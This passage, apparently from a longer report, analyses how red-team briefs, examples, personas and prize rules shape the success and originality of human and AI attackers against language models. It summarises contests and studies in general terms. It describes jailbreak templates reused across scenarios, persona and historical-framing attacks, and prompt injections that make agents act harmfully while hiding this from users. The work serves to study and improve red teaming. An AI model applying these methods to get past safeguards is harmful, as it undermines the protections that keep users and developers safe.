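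It may help even more to tell people how to find original ideas. *Explicit Instructions to Be Creative and Original*, by Runco, Illies and Reiter-Palmon, compared procedural instructions, which offer a strategy, with conceptual ones, which explain what to aim for, in a study of 211 college students. The procedural instructions had the more robust effect, especially on originality. In a red-team brief, a conceptual instruction might define a new attack as one that isn't in the developer's records. A procedural one might suggest listing everything an agent reads and starting with whatever seems least likely to have been checked for security.

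In a separate meta-analysis of 12 studies, Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that longer time limits also raised originality, by 0.89 standard deviations. A company that asks for original attacks but allows only a few hours may lose much of the originality it gained by asking.

### Requirements and suggestions

Briefs often list things to cover, and how a company presents the list can affect how original the results are. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) gave postgraduates an hour to design a health and fitness app on paper from a list of 25 features. In the first experiment, 21 people read that the features were requirements ("The system shall measure calorie intake") and 21 read that they were ideas ("The system might measure calorie intake"). The features were otherwise identical and in the same order. Two judges scored the shuffled,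 anonymous designs from 1 to 5 for originality and practicality.

The designs averaged 3.43 for originality when the list contained ideas and 2.67 when it contained requirements. Twelve of the 21 people given ideas scored 4 or 5 for originality, compared with one of the 21 given requirements. Average practicality was higher with requirements (3.48) than with ideas (2.52).

A second experiment, with 34 people, compared ideas with requirements that the researchers had sorted by priority. Originality averaged 3.06 for ideas and 2.06 for the prioritised requirements, while practicality averaged 1.94 for ideas and 3.12 for the requirements. The experiment had no group with unsorted requirements, so it doesn't show whether sorting them did any additional harm.

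The researchers suspect that the word "requirement" makes people think the problem is already well understood, so they stick to the list. In both experiments, people rated the list as more important for their designs when it contained requirements, but these ratings explained hardly any of the difference in originality, so the cause of that difference remains unclear.

Somewhat less practical ideas are a smaller problem for a red team than for an app designer, because red teamers can try most of their ideas. A company could present its list of harms as suggestions for where to look, and use "must" only for safety rules and reporting. If it needs evidence that someone tested every item, it should assign that testing separately.

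### Examples can inspire people or trap them

Examples are harder to get right. Designers who see an example solution often produce something very similar. Researchers call this design fixation, which *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022) defines, quoting Jansson and Smith, as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". By extension, a red teamer who has just read about three jailbreaks based on fiction is likely to write attacks based on fiction too.

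The overall evidence is more mixed than that suggests. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, reviewed 43 design studies. People who saw examples had more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories but were more novel. Perhaps people explored a smaller area more thoroughly and got past its obvious solutions. A red team that did the same would produce clever variations on known attacks and miss other kinds of attack.

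In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) proposed that some examples restrict people's thinking while others stimulate it. Reviewing earlier research, Mohanani and colleagues report that common examples cause more fixation than unusual ones, and that good examples lead to better designs than flawed examples or none. The most famous jailbreaks may therefore be the worst ones to put in a brief, although they are probably the first to come to mind when someone writes it.

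*Exposure effects in design idea generation* offers two competing explanations for the loss of variety. Designers may conform to the examples without realising it, or the examples may use up some of the available solutions before the designers start. If examples only use up solutions, showing a red team known attacks does no harm, since the developer gains nothing from seeing those attacks again. If people conform, the developer loses attacks they would otherwise have discovered.

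### Five human briefs and one AI attacker

To see how wording affects red teaming, Feffer and colleagues started with five briefs written for human red teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. The briefs ranged from 73 to 373 words.

A language model rewrote each of the five briefs at three levels of specificity for each of three domains: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. This produced 45 sets of instructions. Low-specificity instructions named only the domain, medium-specificity ones named a narrower type of harm within it, and high-specificity ones added a concrete example of that harm.

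The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks for each set. These failed as written, so an automated procedure had the attacker revise them in response to the target's replies. The targets were five models with publicly available weights, including GLM-4.7-Flash itself. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable data. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which attacks succeeded.

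| Feature of the brief | Success rate | How the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% | Researchers assigned it |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% | Researchers measured it after the rewriting |
| Examples: present / absent | 21.7% / 14.4% | Two of the five original briefs had them |
| Definitions of harm: present / absent | 15.1% / 18.7% | Two of the five original briefs had them |

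All four features were statistically significant, and the length of the brief had the strongest association with success in the model Feffer and colleagues fitted. They suggest that a short brief lets the attacker draw on what it already knows and a long one gives it material for a convincing pretext, while a medium one does neither well. In the example attacks they compared, the short brief led to a direct request, and the long brief led to one with an elaborate professional justification.

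The effect of specificity was small and depended on the type of harm. As specificity increased, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 18.9% and then 15.3% in the autonomy domain, and from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5% for physical harm. The rate fell and then rose only for psychological harm, from 20.7% to 16.0% and then 22.7%. The evidence that very vague and very specific briefs both work better than moderately specific ones therefore comes from a single domain.

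The researchers assigned specificity, so this part of the study is a true experiment, but making a brief more specific also changed what the attacker had to achieve. In the autonomy domain, the medium-specificity brief was about copyright violations, and the high-specificity brief mentioned reproducing a long passage from a novel. Models may have stronger safeguards against copying novels than against other harms to autonomy. Because the experiment used only one narrower harm per domain, it can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the target's difficulty.

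The choice of harm also mattered. The researchers estimate that switching to a different harm domain typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target model. They conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the attackers' instructions. This seems right, and it applies equally to human red teams. If a team reports few harms in an area its brief barely mentions, the low count is weak evidence about the model's safety there.

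### Why the result on examples is weaker than it looks

The gap between briefs with and without examples is the largest in the table, at 7.3 percentage points. It doesn't show that examples help attackers succeed, because the researchers never added examples to a brief or took them out. The Anthropic brief had examples, the Meta brief had definitions of harm, the UK brief had both, and the KAIST and Gray Swan briefs had neither.

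Since the UK brief had both, the two briefs with examples differ from the two with definitions only in that one pair includes Anthropic's and the other Meta's. The published averages of 21.7% and 15.1% therefore imply that attacks based on Anthropic's brief succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's, assuming that each brief had a similar number of valid attacks:

2 × 21.7 − 2 × 15.1 ≈ 13.

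Much of the apparent benefit of examples and the apparent harm of definitions could therefore come from the many other differences between these two briefs. Anthropic encourages people to "be creative", ask open questions and make up their own topics. Meta asks people to avoid clearly offensive wording and limits their messages to 30 words. If the rewritten versions kept these features, the advantage of examples might come partly from asking for creativity.

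The very small *p*-values don't solve this problem. Thousands of attacks give a precise success rate for each brief, but there are still only five briefs to compare. Even if the two with examples had the two highest success rates, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two briefs out of five.

Length has a similar problem, because it depended mainly on which original brief the model was rewriting. Even for specificity, the *p*-values are probably too small, because the analysis doesn't account for the fact that the 100 attacks from each rewritten brief were all based on the same text. It accounts only for what they share through the domain, original brief and target.

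Feffer and colleagues repeated the study with an unnamed leading commercial model. As a target, it resisted more attacks than the others. Specificity, examples and definitions still had significant effects on it, but length did not (*p* = 0.33). As the attacker, it succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash had, and specificity and length had significant effects. Examples (*p* = 0.083) and definitions (*p* = 0.18) did not, although the differences were in the same direction as before.

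Both results became highly significant when the researchers removed the term in their statistical model that allows for other differences between the five briefs. They describe this as a fix for overlapping variables, but removing the term hides a real uncertainty, since five briefs can't show whether examples or something else made the difference. The non-significant results are a better guide to what the data can support.

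Examples may still help, and it would be surprising if an AI attacker ignored a pattern it could copy. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the briefs might explain the result, and they are right that trying another wording takes much less work than building a stronger attacker. A company that uses AI attackers should routinely run several briefs.

### Giving AI attackers a persona

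Instructions can also give an attacker an identity. PersonaTeaming, the automated system mentioned earlier, has a language model rewrite harmful requests as a particular character might phrase them. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the system with RainbowPlus, an existing system that varies the risk category and style of attack but has no personas.

The experiment used "expert" characters, such as a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and "ordinary user" characters, such as a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In some conditions, the system also generated new characters to suit each request. Each condition had 200 rounds of ten attacks. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the attacks, was the target and judged the results.

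| Attacker | Success rate | Rounds with at least one success | Word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus, no persona | 11% | 44% | 0.61 |
| With political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 |
| With historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 |
| With generated users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 |
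| Generated experts, without RainbowPlus | 16% | 44% | 0.63 |
| Generated users, without RainbowPlus | 8% | 39% | 0.66 |

Expert personas succeeded more often than ordinary-user personas, but the user personas' attacks had fewer words in common. Variety in meaning was also highest with generated user personas, at 1.11 compared with 0.92 for no persona. But there were only two fixed personas of each kind, and the two experts differed by ten percentage points, so the choice of expert may matter as much as using one.

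The most successful character, the historical revisionist, probably wasn't very inventive. Deng and colleagues think it did well by setting requests in an earlier era, a trick already among RainbowPlus's styles. The revisionist resembles Anna in the earlier example, who got twenty successes from one method.

The results for the generated experts show another way a success rate can mislead. The experts roughly doubled the overall rate, from 11% to 23%, but the share of rounds with any success rose only from 44% to 47%. Most of the gain came from more successes within those rounds, where the average rose from about 2.5 out of ten to nearly five.

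The study provides little evidence about how real mothers or strategists would attack a model. Deng and colleagues describe the personas as sometimes fairly stereotypical, and they didn't test the system with human red teamers. A real yoga instructor could also contribute knowledge that isn't in a short character description, which is a reason to recruit people with different backgrounds instead of simulating them.

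### From AI attackers to people

The briefs in Feffer and colleagues' study are realistic, since organisations wrote the originals for people. Research on design fixation makes it plausible that both people and language models would copy examples. Other effects of the briefs would probably differ between the two. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions of harm lower success by triggering safety refusals, which wouldn't stop a human red teamer from writing an attack. A clear definition might keep people from wasting time on attacks that don't count. Length could also have different effects, because people skim long instructions and can ask a colleague about short ones.

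A more basic problem is that Feffer and colleagues measured success, not novelty. Suppose that examples raise the success rate from 14.4% to 21.7%, as in their data. A team making 1,000 attempts would then get 144 successes without examples and 217 with them. If 10% of the successes without examples are of a previously unknown kind, but only 5% of those with examples are, the number of that kind falls from about 14 to about 11. The company would have 73 more successes but three fewer of the most valuable ones. At these success rates, examples would lower the number of successes of an unknown kind if they reduced the unknown share by more than a third.

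A team could check part of this without running a new study, because Feffer and colleagues offer their attacks to other researchers on request. The team could sort the attacks by kind and see whether the briefs with examples produced less variety. The result would apply only to AI attackers and depend on just five briefs, but it would show whether the concern is realistic.

### A briefing experiment with human red teamers

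To find out how examples and requests for originality affect people, researchers could randomly assign experienced red teamers to one of six briefs. Each brief would combine one of two requests with one of three sets of examples:

| Request | No examples | Three famous attacks | Three unusual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find as many successful attacks as you can | A | B | C |
| Find attacks unlike any you know of | D | E | F |

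Everyone would work alone for a day on the same unfamiliar agent guarding a secret word, as in the work sample for applicants. They would get the same definition of success and the same fixed pay, since a bonus could easily have a larger effect than the wording. The unusual examples should be attacks the developer has already blocked, so that participants don't get a working attack on a real product from the brief.

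To avoid the problem with Feffer and colleagues' five briefs, the researchers should write at least four versions of each brief, of similar length, and check that the results hold across versions. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a phrase that happens to work well for the effect of examples.

The main outcome should be the number of previously unknown kinds of attack that each person finds. As in the test of team designs, staff would judge this without knowing who had which brief. The developer should write down its rules for telling kinds apart before the experiment starts. Three other outcomes would help to explain the result:

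- the success rate, for comparison with the simulations
- the number of different kinds among each person's successes, familiar or not
- the share of all attempts, including failures, that resemble any of the six examples.

The last of these requires groups without examples, because some people would try the famous attacks anyway. The experiment could also help distinguish between the two explanations of fixation. If examples merely use up known solutions, people who see them should find as many unknown kinds of attack as people who don't. If people conform to examples, those who see them should find fewer.

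If people find an average of one unknown kind each with one set of examples and 1.5 with another, the researchers would need about 80 people per set to detect this difference, or 240 in total, on the same assumptions as for the team experiment. They would need twice as many if the variance is double. Comparing the two requests requires no extra recruits because it uses the same people. Testing whether examples are more harmful under one request than the other would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size, so a first experiment should probably leave that question open.

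The researchers should also give all the briefs to an AI attacker and have it attack the same agent. If the briefs that lead the AI to the largest number of unknown kinds of attack do the same for people, companies could screen new wordings cheaply on a model before giving them to a human team.

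## Reward experiments, prize contests and bounties

A red team's pay can conflict with its brief, for example when the brief calls for attacks nobody has seen before but the prizes go to whoever succeeds most often. Feffer and colleagues found that incentives in human exercises ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. A company choosing among these needs to know whether money makes people more original and which results it should pay for.

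### Does money make people more creative?

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether rewards make people more creative. Some think that people who work for a reward feel controlled, lose interest in the task and become less creative. Others think the reward adds to whatever interest they already had. Kim (2022), in *An Experimental Examination of Incentive and Sorting Effects of Pay-for-Performance*, reviews the dispute and cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Byron and Khazanchi, which found that rewards for creative performance raised creativity by 0.62 standard deviations in experiments but by only 0.07 in field studies. At those effect sizes, the average rewarded person would outscore about 73% of unrewarded people in the experiments and about 53% in the field studies.

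Neither number is a good guide to red teaming. Many of the experiments studied children, offered tiny sums or non-cash rewards, and set tasks such as making up story titles. The field studies often relied on employees' own descriptions of how their employer rewarded creativity, and because such descriptions are unreliable, they could hide a real effect.

Kim's own experiment used adults, realistic pay and tasks closer to office work. People did more creative work when some of their pay depended on it than when their pay was fixed, and more still when a larger part depended on it. The gain was much bigger for people with more freedom in how they did the task, and it was also bigger when people could choose how they were paid. A company could give recruits a similar choice between a day rate and a lower rate with bonuses.

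The comparison with fixed pay matters more here than the general question of whether incentives work, because fixed pay is close to what a red teamer gets for completing a session. Most research on incentives measures ordinary performance. In a meta-analysis by Kim, Gerhart and Fang, incentives raised performance on interesting tasks by 0.33 standard deviations when they were weak, 0.51 when they were moderate and 0.62 when they were strong. On a second measure of strength, strong incentives did slightly worse than moderate ones (0.54 against 0.59). A token bonus therefore probably does less than a substantial one, but a huge bonus may add little more.

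Two other meta-analyses examined how incentives affect the quality and quantity of work. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, found that incentives predicted quantity better than interest in the work did, but interest predicted quality better. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, found that individual incentives had a larger effect on quality (0.39) than on quantity (0.28). These results can both be true, because the first compares incentives with interest and the second compares two effects of incentives. But higher quality doesn't necessarily mean more originality.

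Public recognition may be a poor substitute for money. CBIA's *To Reward Creative Employees, Offer Money, Not Plaudits* describes five experiments by Mehta and co-authors that compared cash with social recognition as rewards for creativity. Recognition did not necessarily make people more creative, even when the task emphasized originality. This is a reason to doubt that a leaderboard alone will produce original attacks.

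All of these studies are about harmless work. The closest evidence on harmful ideas is the competition research described earlier, but those experimenters changed people's mindset, not their pay. The reward studies suggest that a company that wants originality should pay for it, but they don't show how much the company would gain.

### Contests that count successes

Contests for attacking AI agents have mostly based prize money on the number of successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on one of the largest, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

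The rules are in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which divides the $171,800 in prizes as follows:

| Prize | Amount | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | The most scenarios broken, with ties decided by speed |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Every success, at an equal rate |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Being first to break all of a week's scenarios on one model |
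| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that a model refuses |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first success by each of 50 new people |

About three quarters of the money depended on the number of successes. Contestants could earn credit only once for each combination of model and scenario, so they gained nothing by resubmitting the same success. But the rules didn't stop them from using one trick on every combination. The quickest way to win a "first-break" bounty was probably to find a trick that worked on everything, though these bounties sound like rewards for discovery. The rules did require "meaningfully distinct" entries for the over-refusal prizes, but those prizes weren't for attacks.

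Reusing one attack could pay well. Zou and colleagues describe a template that worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Google models and 33% on two others, with only the harmful task changed. Across 44 scenarios and all five models, that would be about 96 successes, worth $480 at the $5 rate in Gray Swan's own example.

The contest's scoring did not measure how varied a contestant's attacks were. Gray Swan profiled a contestant who tied for first place with 924 successes and came fourth on speed, so at least four people must have had the same score. They had probably broken every scenario on every model that counted, since 924 is exactly 21 × 44. The contest could then separate them only by speed, even if one had used thirty kinds of attack and another three.

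### The same template in 21 scenarios

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking agents with prompt injections. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this to the user in its final reply. The contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

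The researchers looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly the same text. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the next four groups also came from one person each. The paper doesn't compare payment rules, so it can't show that the prizes caused people to reuse attacks. They might do so even without a prize.

For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This could mean either that attackers kept finding new ideas or that they kept reusing the same template. The researchers think some steeper stretches came from people finding an effective strategy and reapplying it. To detect diminishing returns, they would have to plot the number of different kinds of attack against the number of attempts.

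Payouts from these and other contests differ enormously, largely because their organisers count different things as a success:

| Contest | People | Attempts | Successes | Prize money | Money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 | About $3 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 | About $5 |
| Anthropic's 2025 demo | 339 | Over 300,000 | 4 winning teams | $55,000 | $13,750 per team |
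| Stormrae | 14,959 | 64,526 | 5 | Over $28,000 | About $5,600 |

The Stormrae figures come from a company press release published by AM 590 The Answer, *Stormrae Hosts Record Breaking Solana-Based AI Challenge With 15,000 Participants*. Contestants bought credits, and 70% of the proceeds went into the prize pool. They averaged just over four attempts each, compared with about 900 in the contest that Zou and colleagues describe. Charging people to play is a bad idea for a red team, which needs them to try things that probably won't work.

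The prizes have since grown. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored a $300,000 contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), contestants attacked models inside the software that companies use to run agents in real products. This setting makes the attacks more realistic, but more money won't make them more varied if the prizes still go to whoever has the most successes.

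Smaller details of the scoring can also discourage exploration. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* broke ties by contestants' success rates. Failed attempts carried no direct penalty, but a contestant who expected a close finish would have had reason to stick to attacks that were likely to work.

### Paying for an attack that works on everything

Anthropic has instead offered large bounties for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. Its *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for attacks that were both "novel" and "universal". In 2025, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised the maximum to $25,000.

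Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-month test in which attackers tried to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. An attack counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, averaging about 16 hours each.

A public challenge followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a borderline universal one. The other two used several jailbreaks each. Anthropic therefore also paid for jailbreaks that were not universal, and the two teams that used several may have shown it more kinds of weakness.

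A bounty for universal attacks removes much of the reward for repetition. A contest that counts successes would pay Anna, from the earlier example, twenty times for her one trick, while this bounty would pay her at most once. But Ben might get nothing for his previously unknown attack if it worked on only one topic. An old trick can also work widely, so the word "novel" in Anthropic's 2024 offer matters, provided the judges enforce it.

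Better defences may also push people towards new attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker facing that system can't earn much by copying familiar tricks.

### A shared bounty in numbers

OpenAI tried a different rule in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models kept following higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's order not to reveal a password, when a user tried to override them. The researchers recruited 127 remote workers across the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task.

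On top of base pay, the researchers put $30 into a pot for each worker assigned to a combination, usually 17 workers for a total of $510. Everyone who succeeded on that combination shared the pot. Workers earned nothing extra for a new method or a fast one.

| System | Average attempts per worker and task | Workers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% |
| The same model after extra training | 52.4 | 11.7% |
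| The trained model with a monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% |

The training clearly helped. The evidence that the monitor helped is weaker, because the last two rates represent about 31 and 19 successes, and that difference could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues take the extra attempts on the harder systems as a sign of extra effort, but people presumably stop once they succeed, so a harder system would draw more attempts even if everyone were equally persistent. The study also had no group without a bounty, so we can't tell from it what the money achieved.

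What would a worker gain from a new kind of attack under this rule? It depends on how many others succeed. Suppose each of the *n* workers succeeds independently with probability *q*. The chance that at least one succeeds, so that the pot *B* is paid out, is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By symmetry, each worker can expect an *n*th of the payout. Dividing by *q* gives the average share of someone who does succeed:

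*B* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) / (*nq*).

With 17 workers and $510, a success is worth $83 on average against GPT-5-Mini, $225 against the trained model and $302 against the trained model with a monitor.

Suppose a known attack takes one hour and succeeds at the rate in the table, while a new attack takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time on every system. These last two figures are invented, and 40% is probably generous for the hardest system. On the trained model, the known attack earns 0.117 × $225, or about $26 an hour. The new one earns 0.40 × $225 over four hours, or about $23 an hour.

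These figures assume that one worker's success says nothing about anyone else's. If the other 16 workers all use the same known attack, they might instead all succeed or all fail together. When they succeed, each person's share is only $30. When they fail, someone with a different attack that works takes the whole $510. The table shows the expected bonus per hour in both cases:

| System | Known attack, independent | New attack, independent | Known attack, all together | New attack, others all together |
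|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | $30 | $8 | $11 | $34 |
| After extra training | $26 | $23 | $4 | $45 |
| With a monitor | $21 | $30 | $2 | $48 |

In the independent case, the new attack pays better only on the hardest system. The size of the pot doesn't affect this choice, because both attacks earn the same share if they work. A new attack that takes four times as long must succeed four times as often to pay equally well. Against GPT-5-Mini that would require a success rate of 145%, so no new attack could compete.

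In the other case, the new attack pays better on every system. The rule rewards people for succeeding where others fail, which is a rough measure of novelty when everyone else is using the same tricks. Real workers would fall somewhere between the two cases. The study's averages can't show where, but the number of winners on each combination could. If most combinations had either no winners or many, the workers' successes were far from independent.

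A sensible worker with time to spare would try the known attack first and turn to the new one only if it failed. The developer would then rarely see new attacks on its weakest systems, unless it told workers that the known attack no longer counted.

### Duplicates, secrecy and newcomers

Security bug bounties have long faced a similar problem, and they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. This gives people a reason to look where others haven't, but it can leave many skilled people unpaid. About six of the 17 workers beat GPT-5-Mini. If they had all used the same weakness, a first-only rule would have paid one of them.

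Bounties also usually pay more for severe flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional critical findings could earn $172,000. Severity, too, is different from novelty, since a familiar type of flaw in a vital system can be worth more than a new type in a trivial one.

Competition for prizes gives people a reason to keep their methods secret, and organisers often require them to. Zou and colleagues describe a contest that prohibited sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ended. Guo and colleagues also wanted to discourage sharing, because it would make individual workers look more capable than they were. Under their rule, a sole winner who tells one colleague receives a payment of $255 instead of $510.

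The rule is less effective against a private deal. If five other people have already succeeded, a sixth winner gets $85. If that winner passes the method to a friend, the pair gets about $146 in total and the other five each get less. A company that relies on such a pot should check for winning attacks with suspiciously similar wording.

Secrecy fits the earlier suggestion that red teamers should begin by working separately, but it also prevents them from building on each other's discoveries. A company could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and sharing by paying for a first round of attacks, showing everyone a selection, and then paying separately for attacks that develop those further.

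People who don't know what others have found will also submit more duplicates. Publishing a list of known attacks would reduce duplicates, but the research on examples suggests that the list could narrow people's thinking. It may be safer to wait until contestants submit an attack before telling them whether it is already known.

Recruiting new people could uncover more kinds of attack than giving the same people more hours. Suppose Ben works in sessions of 40 attempts and expects to find one new kind of attack in the first session, half of one in the second and a quarter in the third, because he is running out of ideas. His three sessions would yield 1.75 new kinds on average, while one session each from Ben and two equally good people would yield three if their ideas don't overlap. This rate of decline is hypothetical, but a company could estimate the real one from its own records.

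Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. To attract new people, the company has added beginner challenges and training certificates. Its earlier $100 prizes for a first success served a similar purpose and made up only 3% of the prize money.

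Opening a bounty to everyone can also overwhelm the judges. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one. If a report takes almost no effort to write and might win money, people will send in many bad ones. Judging novelty takes longer than checking whether an attack worked, so a company that pays for novelty should have software reject failed attacks first.

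### How judges could price novelty

Some contests have tried to reward more than the number of successes. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a $10,000 contest that gave extra points for solving levels early and for solving levels that few other teams solved. The second bonus favours new methods if familiar ones fail on the hard levels, but a team could still win with an old trick that others hadn't tried there. Microsoft's official rules broke ties for the top places by speed.

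A small contest in 2025 came closer. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* offered four $250 prizes at a hacking conference and announced that they would reward creativity and persistence over speed. One was for the wildest or most creative attack, the kind that makes judges say "I never would have thought of that." The others were for elegance, skilful persuasion and the shortest successful attack. The prizes totalled only $1,000, but the approach would work with larger sums.

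Surprise depends on what the judges already know, however, so they should also check each attack against the company's record of known kinds.

Software can help to sort the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues had language models describe the strategies in their contestants' attacks, then grouped the more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters and finally reduced them to 27 strategies. A company that paid a bonus for each new strategy might reward slight variations if it used the nearly 1,000 narrow clusters, but would count almost any attack as familiar if it used the 27 broad categories.

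Contestants could also reword an old attack until the software no longer recognised it. A better test is whether the fix for a known attack also stops the new one. If it does, the company has learned little about what else to repair, however different the new attack's wording. People would still have to judge cases where no fix exists yet.

An attack's success rate on other models is also informative, but it measures strength rather than novelty. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 44 attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, beat Opus. A company might pay extra for attacks that beat its most resistant system, as long as it doesn't assume that this rewards novelty.

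The choice of rule can reverse who earns more. Suppose a company has $1,000 to divide between Anna, with twenty successes of one kind, and Ben, with four successes of four kinds, including one previously unknown kind:

| Payment rule | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed pay | $500 | $500 |
| Everything to the person with the most successes | $1,000 | $0 |
| Equal pay for each success | $833 | $167 |
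| An equal pot for each kind, shared by those who found it | $125 | $875 |
| Only previously unknown kinds | $0 | $1,000 |

The fourth rule applies OpenAI's shared pot to kinds of attack instead of to targets. If 17 people find the same kind, each gets a seventeenth of its pot, while someone who finds a kind alone gets all of it. The company doesn't have to decide how surprising each attack is, but it still has to decide which attacks are of the same kind. It can't announce payments until the contest ends, because it doesn't know before then how many people will share each pot.

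If a company pays only for unknown kinds of attack, the red teamer bears the risk. Even someone as good as Ben would often find none in 40 attempts, and would then earn nothing for a day's competent work. Many people would refuse those terms, or would call a variation on an old trick a discovery. Paying for the hours worked, plus a bonus for each unknown kind, avoids most of these problems.

The bonus has to be large enough to compete with any payment for ordinary successes. At $5 per success, Anna earns $100 and Ben $20, so an $80 bonus for his previously unknown attack would only make their earnings equal. A company that wants people to work like Ben should offer several times that, or stop paying for repeated successes of the same kind.

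## Results and interviews from recruited red teams

Contest organisers usually publish how many attacks succeeded but say little about the attackers. Some companies and universities have studied their own red teams more closely, and other researchers have interviewed people who attack models at work or for fun. Hardly any of these studies measured novelty, so they are better evidence of where attackers look and how the work affects them than of who discovers something new.

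### A few workers, most of the attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the earliest large exercises, for which Anthropic hired 324 Americans. It recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. The workers held short conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it say harmful things. Anthropic asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

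Because the models are long obsolete, that success rate is now only of historical interest. The findings about the workers are more relevant today. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Some were also much more effective than others at getting harmful replies.

Hiring the most prolific or most effective workers may not produce an inventive red team, because someone can be prolific without being inventive. Some workers wrote one insulting request as a template and filled in the blanks differently each time. This was sensible because Anthropic paid them by the set of conversations.

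Effectiveness isn't a good guide to novelty either. Ganguli and colleagues estimated effectiveness using software that scored how harmful the chatbot's replies were, trained on workers' judgments from the same exercise. If a worker tried a harm that few others had, the software would have had few examples to learn from and might have scored the reply as harmless. People also didn't agree much about which attacks succeeded. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks on the workers' five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

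Nobody scored the attacks for novelty, but there is some evidence of what the crowd missed. The chatbots were trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, yet the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. A few Anthropic staff, testing the models informally, got offensive replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the nearly 39,000 attempts by 324 workers. The researchers had kept the instructions vague to encourage creativity, and admitted they didn't know how to strike the right balance.

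The exercise can't show what sort of person makes a good red teamer. Only 115 workers filled in a survey about their background, and Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so the researchers couldn't match the answers to the attacks. Of the 115, 74 had at least a college degree, but we don't know whether their attacks were better. A company that wants to learn this from its own red team could give each person a code number and use it on both the survey and the attacks.

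### Structured briefs and where people look

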